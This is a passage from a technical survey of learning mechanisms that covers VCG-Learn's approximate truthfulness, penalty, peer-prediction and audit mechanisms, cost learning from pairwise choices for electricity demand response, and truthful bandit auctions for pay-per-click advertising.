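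The usual argument for VCG takes care of the current lie. With the price written as Fᵢ − Gᵢ, agent i's utility from an outcome ω is

uᵢ = vᵢ(ω) + Gᵢ(ω) − Fᵢ

Her reports can't change Fᵢ. When she is honest, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest sum of Gᵢ and its estimate of her value. If that estimate were exact, as it is for an agent who bids, the mechanism would already choose the best outcome for her, and no lie could help. When the estimate is inexact, a lie can gain her at most the sum of the estimation errors for the allocations she would get by lying and by being honest. As long as the confidence bounds hold, this sum is at most twice her margin. In the example, this limit is 0.15, and the two lies gained 0.055. As in the welfare regret bound for ETC, the margins add up to order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) over T rounds, and the extra 4 covers the few rounds in which a bound fails.

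Under OPT, an agent can still benefit from a lie after she has corrected it. Suppose agent 1 inflates her reports under OPT and AGE. Agent 2 then gets the item less often, so the mechanism collects fewer reports from agent 2, and agent 2's lower bound, which is the price agent 1 pays, stays low. Even if agent 1 corrected every one of her reports, the mechanism would still lack the reports it missed from agent 2.

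Forced exploration limits this advantage. Agent 2 gets the item once in every bracket whatever agent 1 reports, so her margin has to shrink. If agent 2 reports from a fixed distribution, the mechanism's estimate of her will be within its margin of the same average whether or not agent 1 has lied, so the estimates in the two cases can differ by only a few margins. The bound grows with n because the estimate of each of the n agents can differ in this way, and these differences can affect both the outcome and the price.

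The proof of the ETC result assumes that the other agents' reports would be the same whether or not agent i lied, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. It holds if the others are honest or follow a fixed plan for lying, but not if they react to what happens to them.

For example, suppose only two agents compete for the item and agent 1 values it at 0.5. Agent 2 reports 0.9 each time she gets the item until she first loses an exploitation round, then always reports zero. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 wins every exploitation round. But if agent 1 reports 1 after her first free trial, she wins the next exploitation round and agent 2 starts reporting zero. Agent 1 can then report honestly and will keep winning, at a price that falls towards zero. Her gain approaches 0.5 per round, so her total gain grows in proportion to T. A false bid of 1 would eventually have the same effect, so the guarantee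 for bidders needs the same qualification.

### How large the bound is

With noise of σ = 0.5, two allocations (the item or nothing) and K = 10, the ETC bound comes to the following:

| Rounds | Bound on total gain | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 50,000 | about 1 |
| 1 million | about 410,000 | 0.41 |
| 100 million | about 10 million | 0.10 |
| 100 billion | about 1.2 billion | 0.012 |

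No allocation is worth more than 1 per round, so for the first 50,000 rounds the theorem's bound on the gain exceeds the full value of the item. The bound falls to 0.01 per round only after about 170 billion rounds. For OPT with ten agents, the bound stays above 1 per round for about the first 37 billion rounds.

This is a worst-case bound. In the example with values of 0.62 and 0.60, agent 1 would gain roughly 65,000 over a million rounds by reporting zero throughout under AGE, which is about a sixth of the bound. The gain in a close contest can still be substantial, and most of it comes from the wide margins in the price rule. Where the values are far apart, an agent may have nothing to gain once the estimates are reasonably accurate.

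### Whether small gains matter

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) objects to relying on approximate truthfulness, as the earlier mechanism of Nazerzadeh and colleagues does. The objection applies equally to VCG-Learn. An agent may rationally lie even for a small gain, and the lie itself may be large. Expecting others to lie can give her more reason to lie too. The outcome is then unpredictable and possibly much worse than the one the designer intended.

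The first part of this objection is right. Under AGE, agent 1 gains the same 0.055 whether she shades her reports to just below 0.60 or reports zero every time. If she reports zero, the price agent 2 pays is based on the next-highest value, 0.20, instead of agent 1's. Agent 2 then pays 0.125, whereas agent 1 would have paid 0.525. The seller therefore loses far more than agent 1 gains, although welfare falls by only 0.02.

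Under ETC, the limit on what an agent can gain by lying is the same however much the others lie, as long as they don't react to her. Under OPT, this isn't guaranteed if the others' lies change over time.

Babaioff and colleagues concede that approximate truthfulness is enough where agents can be expected to lie only for significant gains. Kandasamy and colleagues argue that agents unsure of their values may not pursue negligible gains. This argument is stronger for some lies than for others. To profit from a mistake in the mechanism's estimate, an agent has to know her value better than the mechanism does, which is unlikely early on. But agent 1 in the example needs only a rough idea of her value. Once she has lost a few rounds and seen what the seller pays her for losing, several hundred rewards would be enough for her to learn that winning is worth less. Over a million rounds, she would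 receive far more rewards than that.

### Stronger guarantees in other settings

Later work offers stronger guarantees by changing what agents know or what the mechanism can observe. Huh and Kandasamy's mechanism includes a penalty for false reports. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that pays agents according to how their reports compare with others'. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) describes one that uses no payments and audits some of the winners.

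| | Built-in penalty | Adaptive payments | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents know when they report | Their own values in every round | What they have just observed, at a cost to themselves | Their benefit from the item in this round |
| What the mechanism observes | Reports, and after each round the objective it should have pursued | Reports, plus the correct answers in an initial phase | Reports, plus the winner's true benefit if it audits her |
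| Guarantee | Honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium | Honesty is best in all rounds with probability 1 − ε, if the others are honest | An equilibrium with little lost welfare exists, but it may include some lies |
| Rate, up to logarithms | Regret of T^((1+h)/2), for agents who look ahead about T^h rounds | Excess payments of n√T | Regret of at most n², with about n³ audits |

None of these covers agents who have to experience an allocation before they know what it is worth to them.

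### Penalties and differential privacy

In Huh and Kandasamy's setting, a planner repeatedly picks one mechanism from a given collection, such as VCG auctions with different minimum prices. Each mechanism gives agents no reason to lie in a single round when the others are honest. The difficulty is that the planner uses past reports to decide which one to run next. After each round, the planner can work out how well every mechanism in the collection would have done. An algorithm called Hedge then picks the next one at random, with

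probability of a mechanism proportional to exp(η × its total past score)

If η is small, one report hardly affects these probabilities. This is a weak form of differential privacy, which is normally used to protect people's data by ensuring that no single person's entry changes a result much. Because scores and utilities lie between −1 and 1, this property limits an agent's gain from a false report to 16η in each later round.

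In a share λ of rounds, chosen at random, the planner runs a different mechanism whose only purpose is to make lying expensive. For permits, it can post a random price and sell to everyone who bid at least that much. An agent who bids too high may have to buy at a loss, and one who bids too low may miss a bargain. Let β be the least that a false report costs on average when this mechanism runs, and α the number of rounds an agent looks ahead. A lie then gains at most 16ηα and costs at least λβ, so the planner sets

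λ = 16ηα / β

To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, Huh and Kandasamy start with the last lie in an agent's plan. If all the other agents are honest, she loses nothing by replacing it with the truth. The same argument then applies to the lie before it, and so on until none are left.

The penalty mechanism can take up a lot of rounds. If permit values come in steps of 0.1, β is guaranteed to be only 1/420. For agents who each take part in 100 rounds, the published settings make λ equal to 1 until T is about 4.5 billion, so in any shorter run the planner would use only the penalty mechanism. These settings are chosen for a proof, and a planner could probably do better in practice.

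A more basic limit is that when agents take part in every round and care equally about all of them, as VCG-Learn's agents do, α equals T and the regret bound grows in proportion to T. Huh and Kandasamy show that this growth is unavoidable when a single such buyer faces posted prices, because any method that makes honesty an exact equilibrium can lose at least T/4 in revenue compared with the best fixed price. They also assume that agents know their values in all past, present and future rounds. The penalty works by letting a report affect what the agent gets in the same round, so it cannot work if she can report only after experiencing her allocation.

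### Payments that adapt

Han and colleagues study a principal who pays agents to label images. Looking at an image takes effort, and the principal normally doesn't know the right label, so an agent could guess or lie. The principal therefore compares each agent's label with another agent's, a method called peer prediction.

In one example, half the images show cats and half show tigers, each of two agents is right 90% of the time, and looking costs 0.1. The principal pays an agent 5/32 if the two labels agree and fines her 5/32 if they don't. Honest agents agree 82% of the time, so each earns 0.64 × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, which exactly covers the cost of looking. If the other agent is honest, an agent who guesses earns zero on average, and one who always reports the opposite of what she saw loses 0.1 on top of the cost of looking.

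These payments work only if the principal knows how accurate the agents are. If the agents are right only 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time and earn about 0.056, too little to make looking worthwhile. Raising the payment and the fine to 1 would keep agents honest at any shared accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% accuracy the principal would pay 0.64 per label instead of 0.1. Han and colleagues' mechanism starts with generous payments and reduces them as it learns how the agents' labels are related. Its total payments exceed the cost of looking by an amount of order n√T, and they prove that no mechanism that keeps agents honest with high probability can have a better rate.

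This rate is better than T^(2/3) because the principal doesn't have to try bad outcomes to learn. As long as agents are honest, every round provides the same kind of data whatever the payments are.

The mechanism needs correct answers at the start, so that it can pay agents for accuracy until its estimates are good enough. In theory, the length of this phase grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds, T. In a simulation with three agents and a million rounds, it lasted on the order of 100,000 rounds. Han and colleagues then calculated what agents would have earned in 1,000 runs by guessing or by consistently misreporting. Honest reporting always earned at least 0.074 more per round.

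But the guarantee covers only agents who ignore later rounds. It therefore doesn't rule out lying now to get better terms later, which is the main danger in VCG-Learn. Comparing reports also requires agents to observe related things. Two advertisers' earnings from the same slot may be unrelated, in which case one advertiser's report can't be used to check the other's.

### Audits without money

Dai and colleagues consider a planner, such as a food bank, that gives one item per round to one of n agents and can't charge for it. Each agent sees how much she would benefit from the item, then reports an amount to the planner. The planner gives the item to the agent with the highest report and may then pay for an audit that reveals her true benefit. If the audit shows that she exaggerated, she keeps the item but never gets another.

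Suppose the planner audits every winner with probability p. A lie can gain an agent at most 1 now, and it puts all her future benefits at risk with probability p, so she will be honest if she expects more than 1/p in future benefits. The total welfare loss is then at most n(n − 1)/p, and the planner needs pT audits.

A constant p wastes audits early on, when agents have a lot to lose, and deters too little near the end. The main mechanism, AdaAudit, instead raises the audit probability as the number of remaining rounds falls. For a winner in round t it is

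4(1 + n²) / ((T − t) × q × c), or 1 if that is smaller

Here q is an estimate of how often this agent wins, and c is a known minimum benefit that at least one agent always gets from the item. The sum of 1/(T − t) over all rounds grows like log T, so the number of audits is of order n³ log T / c. The welfare loss is at most n², however long the mechanism runs.

Agents might try to distort q, since it determines how often the planner audits them. AdaAudit therefore shows each new estimate to all agents and lets anyone flag it as biased. If someone does, the planner keeps collecting data. Dai and colleagues prove that flagging biased estimates is in agents' own interest.

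With two agents who each win half the time, c = 0.1 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 3,500 audits, and the welfare loss is at most 4. With ten agents who each win a tenth of the time, it gives about 170,000 audits and a loss of at most 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 100 with a constant audit probability, the planner would have to audit 90% of winners.

Even so, AdaAudit doesn't make everyone honest. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (2025), explains why with an example in which one agent's benefit is always 1/3 and the other's is always 2/3. If both are honest, the agent with the lower benefit never gets the item, so she has nothing to lose by claiming 2/3 and hoping to win once before an audit removes her. Dai and colleagues show only that there is an equilibrium in which lies of this kind do little damage,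 and the agents might settle on a different one.

A seller could also audit rewards, for instance by comparing a cloud customer's report with server logs. That would address VCG-Learn's main weakness, that only the agent sees its own reward. But Dai and colleagues' proofs don't show how many audits such a seller would need, because they assume that agents know their benefit before the planner allocates the item.

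## Learning costs from pairwise choices

Under VCG-Learn, each agent reports, in money, how much her allocation turned out to be worth to her. A household that lets the grid operator turn down its heating for an evening may be unable to do that, because being cold has no market price. But it can probably say whether it would rather cut its use by 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) or by 4. Landolt and colleagues designed a mechanism that learns from such choices alone.

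In their model, the allocations are burdens. A planner replaces the seller and pays the agents to take on a task the planner needs done. An agent's utility is her payment minus her cost, and the best outcome has the lowest total cost.

### What VCG pays for a burden

Suppose three households have to cut their use by 4 kWh between them. A cut of a kWh costs the first household 0.1 × a² dollars and each of the others 0.2 × a². The total cost is lowest when the first household cuts 2 kWh and the others 1 each, which costs them $0.40, $0.20 and $0.20. VCG pays each agent what she saves the others:

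payment to agent i = (the others' lowest cost if agent i does nothing) − (the others' cost at the chosen outcome)

Without the first household, the other two would have to cut 2 kWh each, at a total cost of $1.60. Their actual cost is $0.40, so the planner pays the first household the difference, $1.20. The others get about $0.47 each, and the planner pays $2.13 in all for cuts that cost the households $0.80.

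The formula printed in the paper instead takes the first term as the others' lowest cost over all feasible outcomes, including those that assign as much work as possible to agent i. That minimum can't exceed the others' cost at the chosen outcome, so no payment would be positive. The proof that honest agents don't lose money works only if the minimum is over outcomes that leave agent i out, which is presumably the intended rule. The others must then be able to do the job without her. The results on truthfulness and efficiency hold either way, because agent i's answers don't affect the first term.

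### From choices to costs

The planner assumes that agent i's cost is a weighted sum of d known features of the outcome:

cᵢ(a) = θ₁ × φ₁(a) + … + θ_d × φ_d(a)

For example, in a house with d rooms, each feature φ could be the square of the reduction in one room's energy use. The weights θ differ between agents, and the planner has to learn them.

It does so by asking m questions, each of which offers the agent two allocations. Her answers are noisy, and the mechanism describes the noise with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability that she prefers a to a′ is

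1 / (1 + exp(−(cᵢ(a′) − cᵢ(a))))

If two options cost the same, a participant picks each one half the time, and as the difference in cost grows, she picks the cheaper one more often. Cuts of 2 and 4 kWh cost the first household $0.40 and $1.60, so it picks the smaller cut 77% of the time.

The planner reverses this calculation by maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the observed answers most probable. If the household picks the smaller cut 77 times out of 100, the estimated cost difference is log(77/23) = 1.21. The squares of the two cuts differ by 16 − 4 = 12, so the estimated weight is 1.21/12, or about 0.101. Its standard error is 0.02, and 400 answers would halve that. With several features and different questions, the weights can't be calculated this directly, but an ordinary logistic regression can estimate them.

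Choices reveal only differences in cost. Suppose the household also pays $0.50 per event for a smart thermostat, regardless of what the planner asks it to do. That amount is part of both options in every question, so it cancels. No number of questions can uncover it, and the VCG payment won't cover it. Landolt and colleagues therefore assume that an agent who is left out has no cost. They need this assumption only to show that honest agents don't lose money, because the choice of outcome and the gain from lying depend only on differences.

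### Which questions to ask

The planner learns much more from some questions than from others. If it asked the first household to choose between cuts of 2.0 and 2.1 kWh, the answers would be nearly random. After 100 answers, the standard error would be about 0.5, five times the weight.

The mechanism picks its questions by D-optimal design. Let x be the vector of differences between the features of the two options in a question, and let π(x) be the share of the m questions that go to it. The planner chooses the shares that maximise the determinant of

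V = the sum of π(x) × x xᵀ over all possible questions

which roughly minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights could lie. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that the same design also minimises the uncertainty about the worst-measured comparison. For that comparison, xᵀV⁻¹x is exactly d, however many comparisons there are.

The error in an estimated cost difference is at most the product of two factors: the uncertainty about the weights, which is of order √d ignoring logarithms, and how strongly the comparison depends on the badly measured weights, which is about √(d/m). The error is therefore at most of order d/√m for every pair of allocations, including pairs the planner never asked about, so the number of allocations no longer matters.

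No other choice of questions can improve this rate. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose pairs of a language model's answers for people to compare. They proved that with d features and m questions, where d is at least 16 and m is at least d², any method can pick an option worse than the best by 0.0017 × d/√m. Their own method achieves the same rate, but the constant in its guarantee is more than 17,000 times as large, so the bounds give little information about the actual error.

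Much of the difficulty comes from one-sided questions, where one answer is much more likely than the other. The confidence bound that Landolt and colleagues use comes from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) and contains a factor κ that numerical reports would not require. This factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the more likely answer to the most one-sided question the model allows. It is about 57 if costs can differ by up to 4, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

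D-optimal design ignores this because V depends only on the features. With one feature, the planner always asks about the two options that are furthest apart. If the first household can cut anything from 0 to 8 kWh, the planner will keep asking it to choose between those two extremes, whose costs differ by $6.40. There is an 85% chance that 100 answers will all be the same, in which case the estimate is the highest weight the planner allows. A question with a cost difference of about $2.40 would be the most informative, but the planner can't identify it without already knowing the cost. The planner could use early answers to choose better questions later, but agents could then influence the questions by lying, whereas with a fixed design a lie can change only the estimates.

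### The guarantees

In the one-shot version, the planner asks all m questions first, for instance in a questionnaire, and then chooses an outcome and pays once. With probability 1 − δ, the error in any cost difference is at most

ε = √(κ × (log(1/δ) + d × log(4e × c_max × (m − 1)/d))) × √(d / (m − d(d + 1)/2))

where c_max is the highest cost the model allows, and m is large enough for the second logarithm to be at least 1. An agent can then gain at most ε by lying, whatever the others answer, and an honest agent can lose at most ε. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about n × ε. The proof uses the same VCG argument as the one for VCG-Learn.

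The formula gives only a weak guarantee for a realistic number of questions. With three features, c_max = 4, κ = 57 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.3 after 1,000 questions, which is more than half the highest possible cost. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take nearly 900,000 questions.

To handle many rounds, Landolt and colleagues use VCG-Learn's schedule of exploration phases and ever longer exploitation phases, with m questions in each exploration phase. An agent's total gain from lying and an honest agent's total loss are then at most of order d × T^(2/3), and the welfare regret is at most of order n × d × T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The mechanism is therefore asymptotically truthful if, as in the theorem for VCG-Learn, the other agents don't change their answers in response to what happens to them.

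In VCG-Learn, exploration gives agents something useful for free. Here, it puts households through test events that make their homes cold, so the planner has to pay them. The planner pays 2 × c_max per question, enough to cover the highest possible cost of both options. The payment is the same whatever the household answers, so it doesn't distort the household's choice.

Exploration can be expensive for the planner. In 2,000 rounds with five questions per phase, each household answers about 360 questions. If c_max is $5, it receives about $3,600, even if a typical event costs it less than a dollar. Exploration payments total at most 6n × c_max × m^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the planner's average spending on questions per round shrinks over time. Welfare regret leaves these payments out because they are transfers. Landolt and colleagues also don't bound how far the VCG payments may exceed what a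 planner who knew the costs would pay. Their theorems therefore don't limit the planner's regret, whereas the theorems for VCG-Learn limit the seller's.

### The electricity simulation

Landolt and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated households that had to cut their energy use by 15 kWh in total. Each household had 15 possible allocations, and its cost was a weighted sum of the squared cuts in its rooms, with weights drawn between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per kWh². One household answered as if all its weights were higher or lower than they were. The researchers compared the mechanism with a pay-as-bid rule, under which the planner pays each household its estimated cost. The table shows the misreporting household's best result in 20 runs with 1,000 questions per household.

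| Change in the liar's weights | Largest gain, pay-as-bid | Largest gain, VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| +0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| +0.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Under pay-as-bid, an honest household roughly breaks even, so it can make a profit only by overstating its costs. Under VCG, none of these lies gained more than 0.03, even in the liar's best run. This is good evidence that crude exaggeration gains little or nothing under VCG, because adding 0.2 is a big lie when the true weights are between 0.1 and 0.5. It is weaker evidence about lying in general, because the simulation covered only four lies and included no search for the most profitable one.

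In further runs with honest households, the excess cost fell like 1/√m in the one-shot version, and the average welfare regret per round fell like T^(−1/3), as the theory predicts.

### How noisy the answers are

The most questionable assumption is that the planner knows how noisy each agent's choices are. A low-cost household that answers carefully can give the same answers as a high-cost household that answers carelessly. To allow for this, the choice formula multiplies the cost difference by a factor β, but the mechanism treats β as known and sets it to 1.

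Suppose the second of the three households answers more carelessly, with β = 1/2. The planner then estimates the household's weight as 0.1 instead of 0.2 and asks it to cut 1.6 kWh instead of 1. The total cost rises from $0.80 to $0.90, and the household's profit falls from $0.27 to $0.17. Asking more questions would only make the planner more certain of the wrong estimate.

Perfect consistency is also a problem, because a household that always picks the cheaper option never reveals how much cheaper it is, and the planner's estimate rises to the limit. Under the model, this household's answers would count as untruthful, although every one is correct.

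Landolt and colleagues suggest estimating β by offering an agent the same allocation at two different payments and counting how often she takes the higher one. They show that the error still shrinks like 1/√m, though it is larger for agents with a small β. But almost anyone will take $2 over $1 for the same inconvenience, and a person who never makes that mistake may still be unsure whether she prefers a cold bedroom or a cold kitchen. It seems better to vary the payments in ordinary questions, such as a choice between a 2 kWh cut for $0.50 and a 4 kWh cut for $1.50. The answers would show directly how the household trades comfort against money.

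An earlier mechanism, from *No Bidding, No Regret* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023), needs no noise model. Its agents order custom digital goods, such as artwork, and learn what a good is worth only after receiving it. In free trials, the mechanism draws an amount between 0 and 1 uniformly at random and asks the agent whether the good was worth at least that much. She will say yes 70% of the time if the good is always worth 0.7 to her, and also if it is worth 0.4 half the time and 1 otherwise. The share of yes answers therefore estimates the average value, whatever the distribution. Because the agent compares each good with an amount of money, the estimates show the level of her values as well as the differences between them.

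Robertson and Koyejo obtain welfare and revenue regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, but they prove that an agent gains little by lying only for the case where the other agents are honest. Their method also requires agents to compare an outcome with a sum of money. This is easier than stating a value, but it may still be hard for a household that has just spent an evening in the cold.

### From simulated to real households

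A thousand questions is far more than people normally answer. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* reviewed 50 studies that used choice surveys. In the 44 that reported a fixed number of questions, the median was 12 per person and the maximum was 24. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number approaches 20. In this mechanism, noisier answers would also lower the estimated costs, because the planner assumes that the noise stays the same. If the error followed the 1/√m rate, it would be about nine times as large with 12 questions as with 1,000, but with five features the formula for ε applies only when m exceeds 15.

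Surveys can ask each person so few questions because they combine answers from many people. *What Will You Accept?* (Liepold and Madlener, 2025), for example, surveyed 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about letting the grid operator control their appliances, and analysed their choices with a hierarchical model, which uses everyone's answers to improve the estimate for each person. A planner who relies on the VCG argument can't pool participants' answers this way, because an agent's answers would then affect the planner's estimates of the others' costs, and through them her own payment. The planner could still use data from people outside the mechanism as a starting point.

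The same survey suggests that the simulated cost function is too simple. Payment mattered most to respondents, followed by how long and how often the operator would intervene. They also strongly preferred to keep some control. The planner could add duration and control as features, though the error bound grows with each one. If it leaves out a feature that matters, part of the error will remain no matter how many questions participants answer.

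Frequency is harder to include. The mechanism assumes that costs stay fixed from round to round, but frequency makes the cost of one event depend on earlier ones. Weather causes a similar problem, since losing 2 kWh of heating is much worse on a freezing night than on a mild one. Landolt and colleagues leave costs that vary over time, errors in the choice model and tests on real preference data to future work.

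## Auctions in which the value of a click is known but the click rate is not

An online shop can often work out what a click on its advertisement is worth from its profit per sale and the share of visitors who buy something. It is much less likely to know how often users will click the advertisement on a particular page. The seller of the advertising space sees every click, so advertisers can no longer lie about how a round went. They can only misstate what a click is worth to them, and they report that value once, before the first round.

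Babaioff and colleagues study the simplest case, in which n agents compete for one advertising slot over T rounds. Agent i values a click at vᵢ and bids bᵢ. In each round, the seller shows one agent's advertisement and observes whether the user clicks it. The seller can calculate the payments after the last round. If all bids are honest, deciding which advertisement to show is an ordinary bandit problem, and an upper-confidence rule keeps the welfare regret to about √T.

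They require a strict form of truthfulness, in which an honest bid must be at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the other agents bid and whatever pattern of clicks occurs. An agent then has no reason to regret bidding honestly, even if the clicks went badly for her, and she doesn't need any beliefs about click rates to see that honesty is best.

### Payments that depend on unseen clicks

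When an agent's private information is a single number, a classic result by Roger Myerson, which Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos later extended, leaves almost no freedom in setting prices. An agent's clicks must never decrease when she raises her bid. If a bid close to zero costs close to nothing, she must then pay

pᵢ = bᵢ × Cᵢ(bᵢ) − ∫₀^bᵢ Cᵢ(x) dx

where Cᵢ(x) is the number of clicks she would have received with a bid of x, if the other bids and the users' behaviour had stayed the same.

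Suppose an agent bids $0.80 per click and gets 100 clicks. With a bid between $0.30 and $0.50 she would have got 40, and with a lower bid none. The integral of her clicks over bids up to $0.80 is 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 38. She pays her bid times her clicks, minus this integral, which is 80 − 38 = $42. This equals paying $0.30 for each of the first 40 clicks and $0.50 for each of the other 60, so each click costs the lowest bid that would have won it. She can't lower that price by changing her bid, so she does best to bid her true value, which wins exactly the clicks that cost less than they are worth to her.

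To calculate the $42, the seller has to know that a bid of $0.40 would have brought her 40 clicks. But with that bid, the mechanism would have shown other advertisements in some rounds, and users' responses to them, which nobody observed, might have changed its later choices.

An example with two agents and two rounds shows why this is a serious problem. Agent 2 bids $1. In round 1, the mechanism shows agent 1's advertisement if she bids at least $2, and agent 2's otherwise. If agent 1 gets round 1, she also gets round 2. If agent 2 gets round 1 and a user clicks, agent 2 also gets round 2. If nobody clicks and agent 1 bids at least $1, agent 1 gets round 2.

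Now agent 1 bids $3 and receives a click in both rounds. The click in round 1 costs her $2. The price of the click in round 2 depends on whether a user would have clicked agent 2's advertisement if it had been shown in round 1. If so, agent 1 would also have needed to bid $2 to win round 2, so she owes $4 in total. If not, a bid of $1 would have been enough, and she owes $3. The seller can't tell which total is right, because he didn't show agent 2's advertisement in round 1.

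A compromise price doesn't work either. The total charge has to be the same for all bids that win both rounds, or agent 1 would choose the cheapest. If the charge is below $3.80, an agent 1 who values a click at $1.90 gains by bidding $3 in the case where agent 2 would have received a click, since an honest bid would win her nothing. If it is above $3.10, an agent 1 who values a click at $2.10 gains by bidding $1.50 in the other case, because a single click for $1 would leave her with more. The charge would therefore have to be at least $3.80 and at most $3.10, which is impossible.

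### Exploration that ignores the bids

The mechanism in this example could become truthful in two ways. It could ignore the result of round 1 when it chooses an advertisement for round 2, or it could ignore the bids when it chooses one for round 1. Babaioff and colleagues prove that any deterministic mechanism for two agents has to do one or the other in every round. They call a round influential if a click in it can change which advertisement the mechanism shows later. A deterministic rule for choosing advertisements then has truthful payments if and only if it meets two conditions:

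- **Pointwise monotonicity:** whatever the clicks, an agent who raises her bid never loses a round that she would otherwise have won.
- **Exploration separation:** the choice of advertisement in an influential round doesn't depend on the bids.

Pointwise monotonicity is stricter than Myerson's condition, which concerns only the total number of clicks. If an agent could lose round 5 by raising her bid, her payment at the higher bid would depend on whether she would have received a click in that round, which nobody observed. Exploration separation rules out this problem in the two-round example.

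When both conditions hold, the seller can calculate every payment by simulating the mechanism with a lower bid from the agent. The agent would lose some rounds to others, but clicks in those rounds don't affect later choices, so the seller doesn't need to know which clicks the others would have received.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The choice of advertisement may depend only on the ratios between bids, so switching from dollars to cents doesn't change it. A tiny change in a bid must normally have no effect. A truthful agent must never lose money, and the seller must never pay an agent.

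Standard bandit algorithms violate exploration separation. An upper-confidence rule uses the bids in every round and learns from every click, so almost every round is used for both exploration and exploitation.

### The cost in welfare

A good bandit algorithm explores less by giving few trials to options that are clearly worse. An exploration-separated mechanism can't do this when an option is worse only because of a low bid.

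The lower bound of Babaioff and colleagues relies on this restriction. Suppose every agent bids 1 and has a click rate of 1/2, except for one agent whose rate is higher by δ = (n/T)^(1/3). To find her, the mechanism needs about 1/δ² trials of each agent, or n/δ² = n^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in total. If it makes far fewer, it will show the wrong advertisement in a large share of the T rounds and lose δ each time, which also adds up to order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Now suppose instead that all click rates are 1/2, one agent bids 1 and the others bid 1/2. The best choice is obvious, but the mechanism has to run the same trials, since they can't depend on the bids. Every trial of a low bidder loses 1/4. Whatever number of trials the mechanism makes, its worst-case welfare regret is therefore at least of order

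n^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

If one agent is ahead by a fixed gap, the regret of an upper-confidence rule grows only like log T, but an exploration-separated rule that keeps its worst-case regret to at most order T^(2/3) still has regret of nearly T^(2/3) in this case.

With more than two agents, truthfulness requires slightly less than exploration separation, so the bound needs an extra assumption. An influential round may depend on the bids, as long as no agent whose later rounds it affects can win it by raising her bid. Babaioff and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent who changes her bid can't shift a round from one rival to another, and left open whether the bound holds without this assumption. They also proved a bound without the condition on ratios between bids, which still grows like T^(2/3) but no longer increases with n.

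A very simple mechanism matches the main bound up to logarithmic factors. It has two phases:

1. It shows each agent's advertisement in turn, free of charge, for about (T/n)^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3) rounds, and counts the clicks cᵢ.
2. For all remaining rounds, it shows the advertisement with the highest cᵢ × bᵢ. The winner pays the second-highest cᵢ × bᵢ, divided by her own cᵢ, for each click.

With two agents and a million rounds, each gets about 15,000 free rounds. Suppose agent 1 bids $2 and gets 600 clicks in its free rounds, while agent 2 bids $3 and gets 300. Agent 1 wins because its bid times its clicks is 1,200, compared with 900 for agent 2, and it pays 900/600 = $1.50 per click from then on. This is the VCG price for the estimated click rates of 4% and 2%, since agent 1's presence costs agent 2 about $0.06 per round and agent 1 receives 0.04 clicks per round. The mechanism is truthful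 because the bids don't affect the click counts, so the second phase is an ordinary second-price auction with fixed weights.

Requiring truthfulness can increase regret even more when a page has several slots. In *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018) found that regret grows in proportion to T if an advertisement's click rate in one slot reveals nothing about its rate in another. When the click rate is the product of an advertisement factor and a slot factor, their simulations suggest that regret grows as T^(2/3), though the mechanism is truthful only on average over the clicks.

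### The cost in revenue

Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently proved a parallel result for the seller's revenue. They compare a mechanism's revenue over T rounds with the expected revenue of a second-price auction run with known click rates, which is T times the second-highest product of click rate and bid. With two advertisers, any truthful mechanism that always shows an advertisement and depends only on the ratios between bids falls short of this benchmark by at least order T^(2/3) in the worst case. With n advertisers, a two-phase mechanism much like the one above falls short by at most order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

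The lower bound holds even if the seller calculates all payments at the end, and even if the mechanism is not truthful for a small fraction of click patterns. It also covers mechanisms that make random choices, as long as they are truthful for every possible result of those choices.

Devanur and Kakade call the difference between √T and T^(2/3), a factor of T^(1/6), the price of truthfulness. A seller who could rely on honest bids wouldn't have this problem, because he could charge every winner her full bid and collect more than the benchmark. Devanur and Kakade also point out that an earlier auction by Rica Gonen and Elan Pavlov isn't truthful, although its designers had claimed it was, because the only prices that would make it truthful depend on clicks the seller doesn't observe.

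### Random refunds

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) avoids the T^(2/3) bound by using a weaker form of truthfulness. Honest bidding must be best for every pattern of clicks, but only on average over the mechanism's random choices.

Their method rests on a simple fact about the payment formula. The integral in it equals the agent's bid times the average number of clicks she would get with a random lower bid. The seller can't calculate this average, but he can sample it by occasionally lowering her bid at random and running the whole auction that way. The mechanism works as follows:

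1. Each agent submits a bid bᵢ.
2. For each agent separately, the mechanism keeps her bid with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it replaces the bid with bᵢ × γ^(1/(1−ε)), where γ is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. It runs the auction once, for all T rounds, with the resulting bids.
4. If the mechanism kept her bid, the agent pays bᵢ × (her clicks). If it lowered her bid, she pays bᵢ × (her clicks) × (1 − 1/ε).

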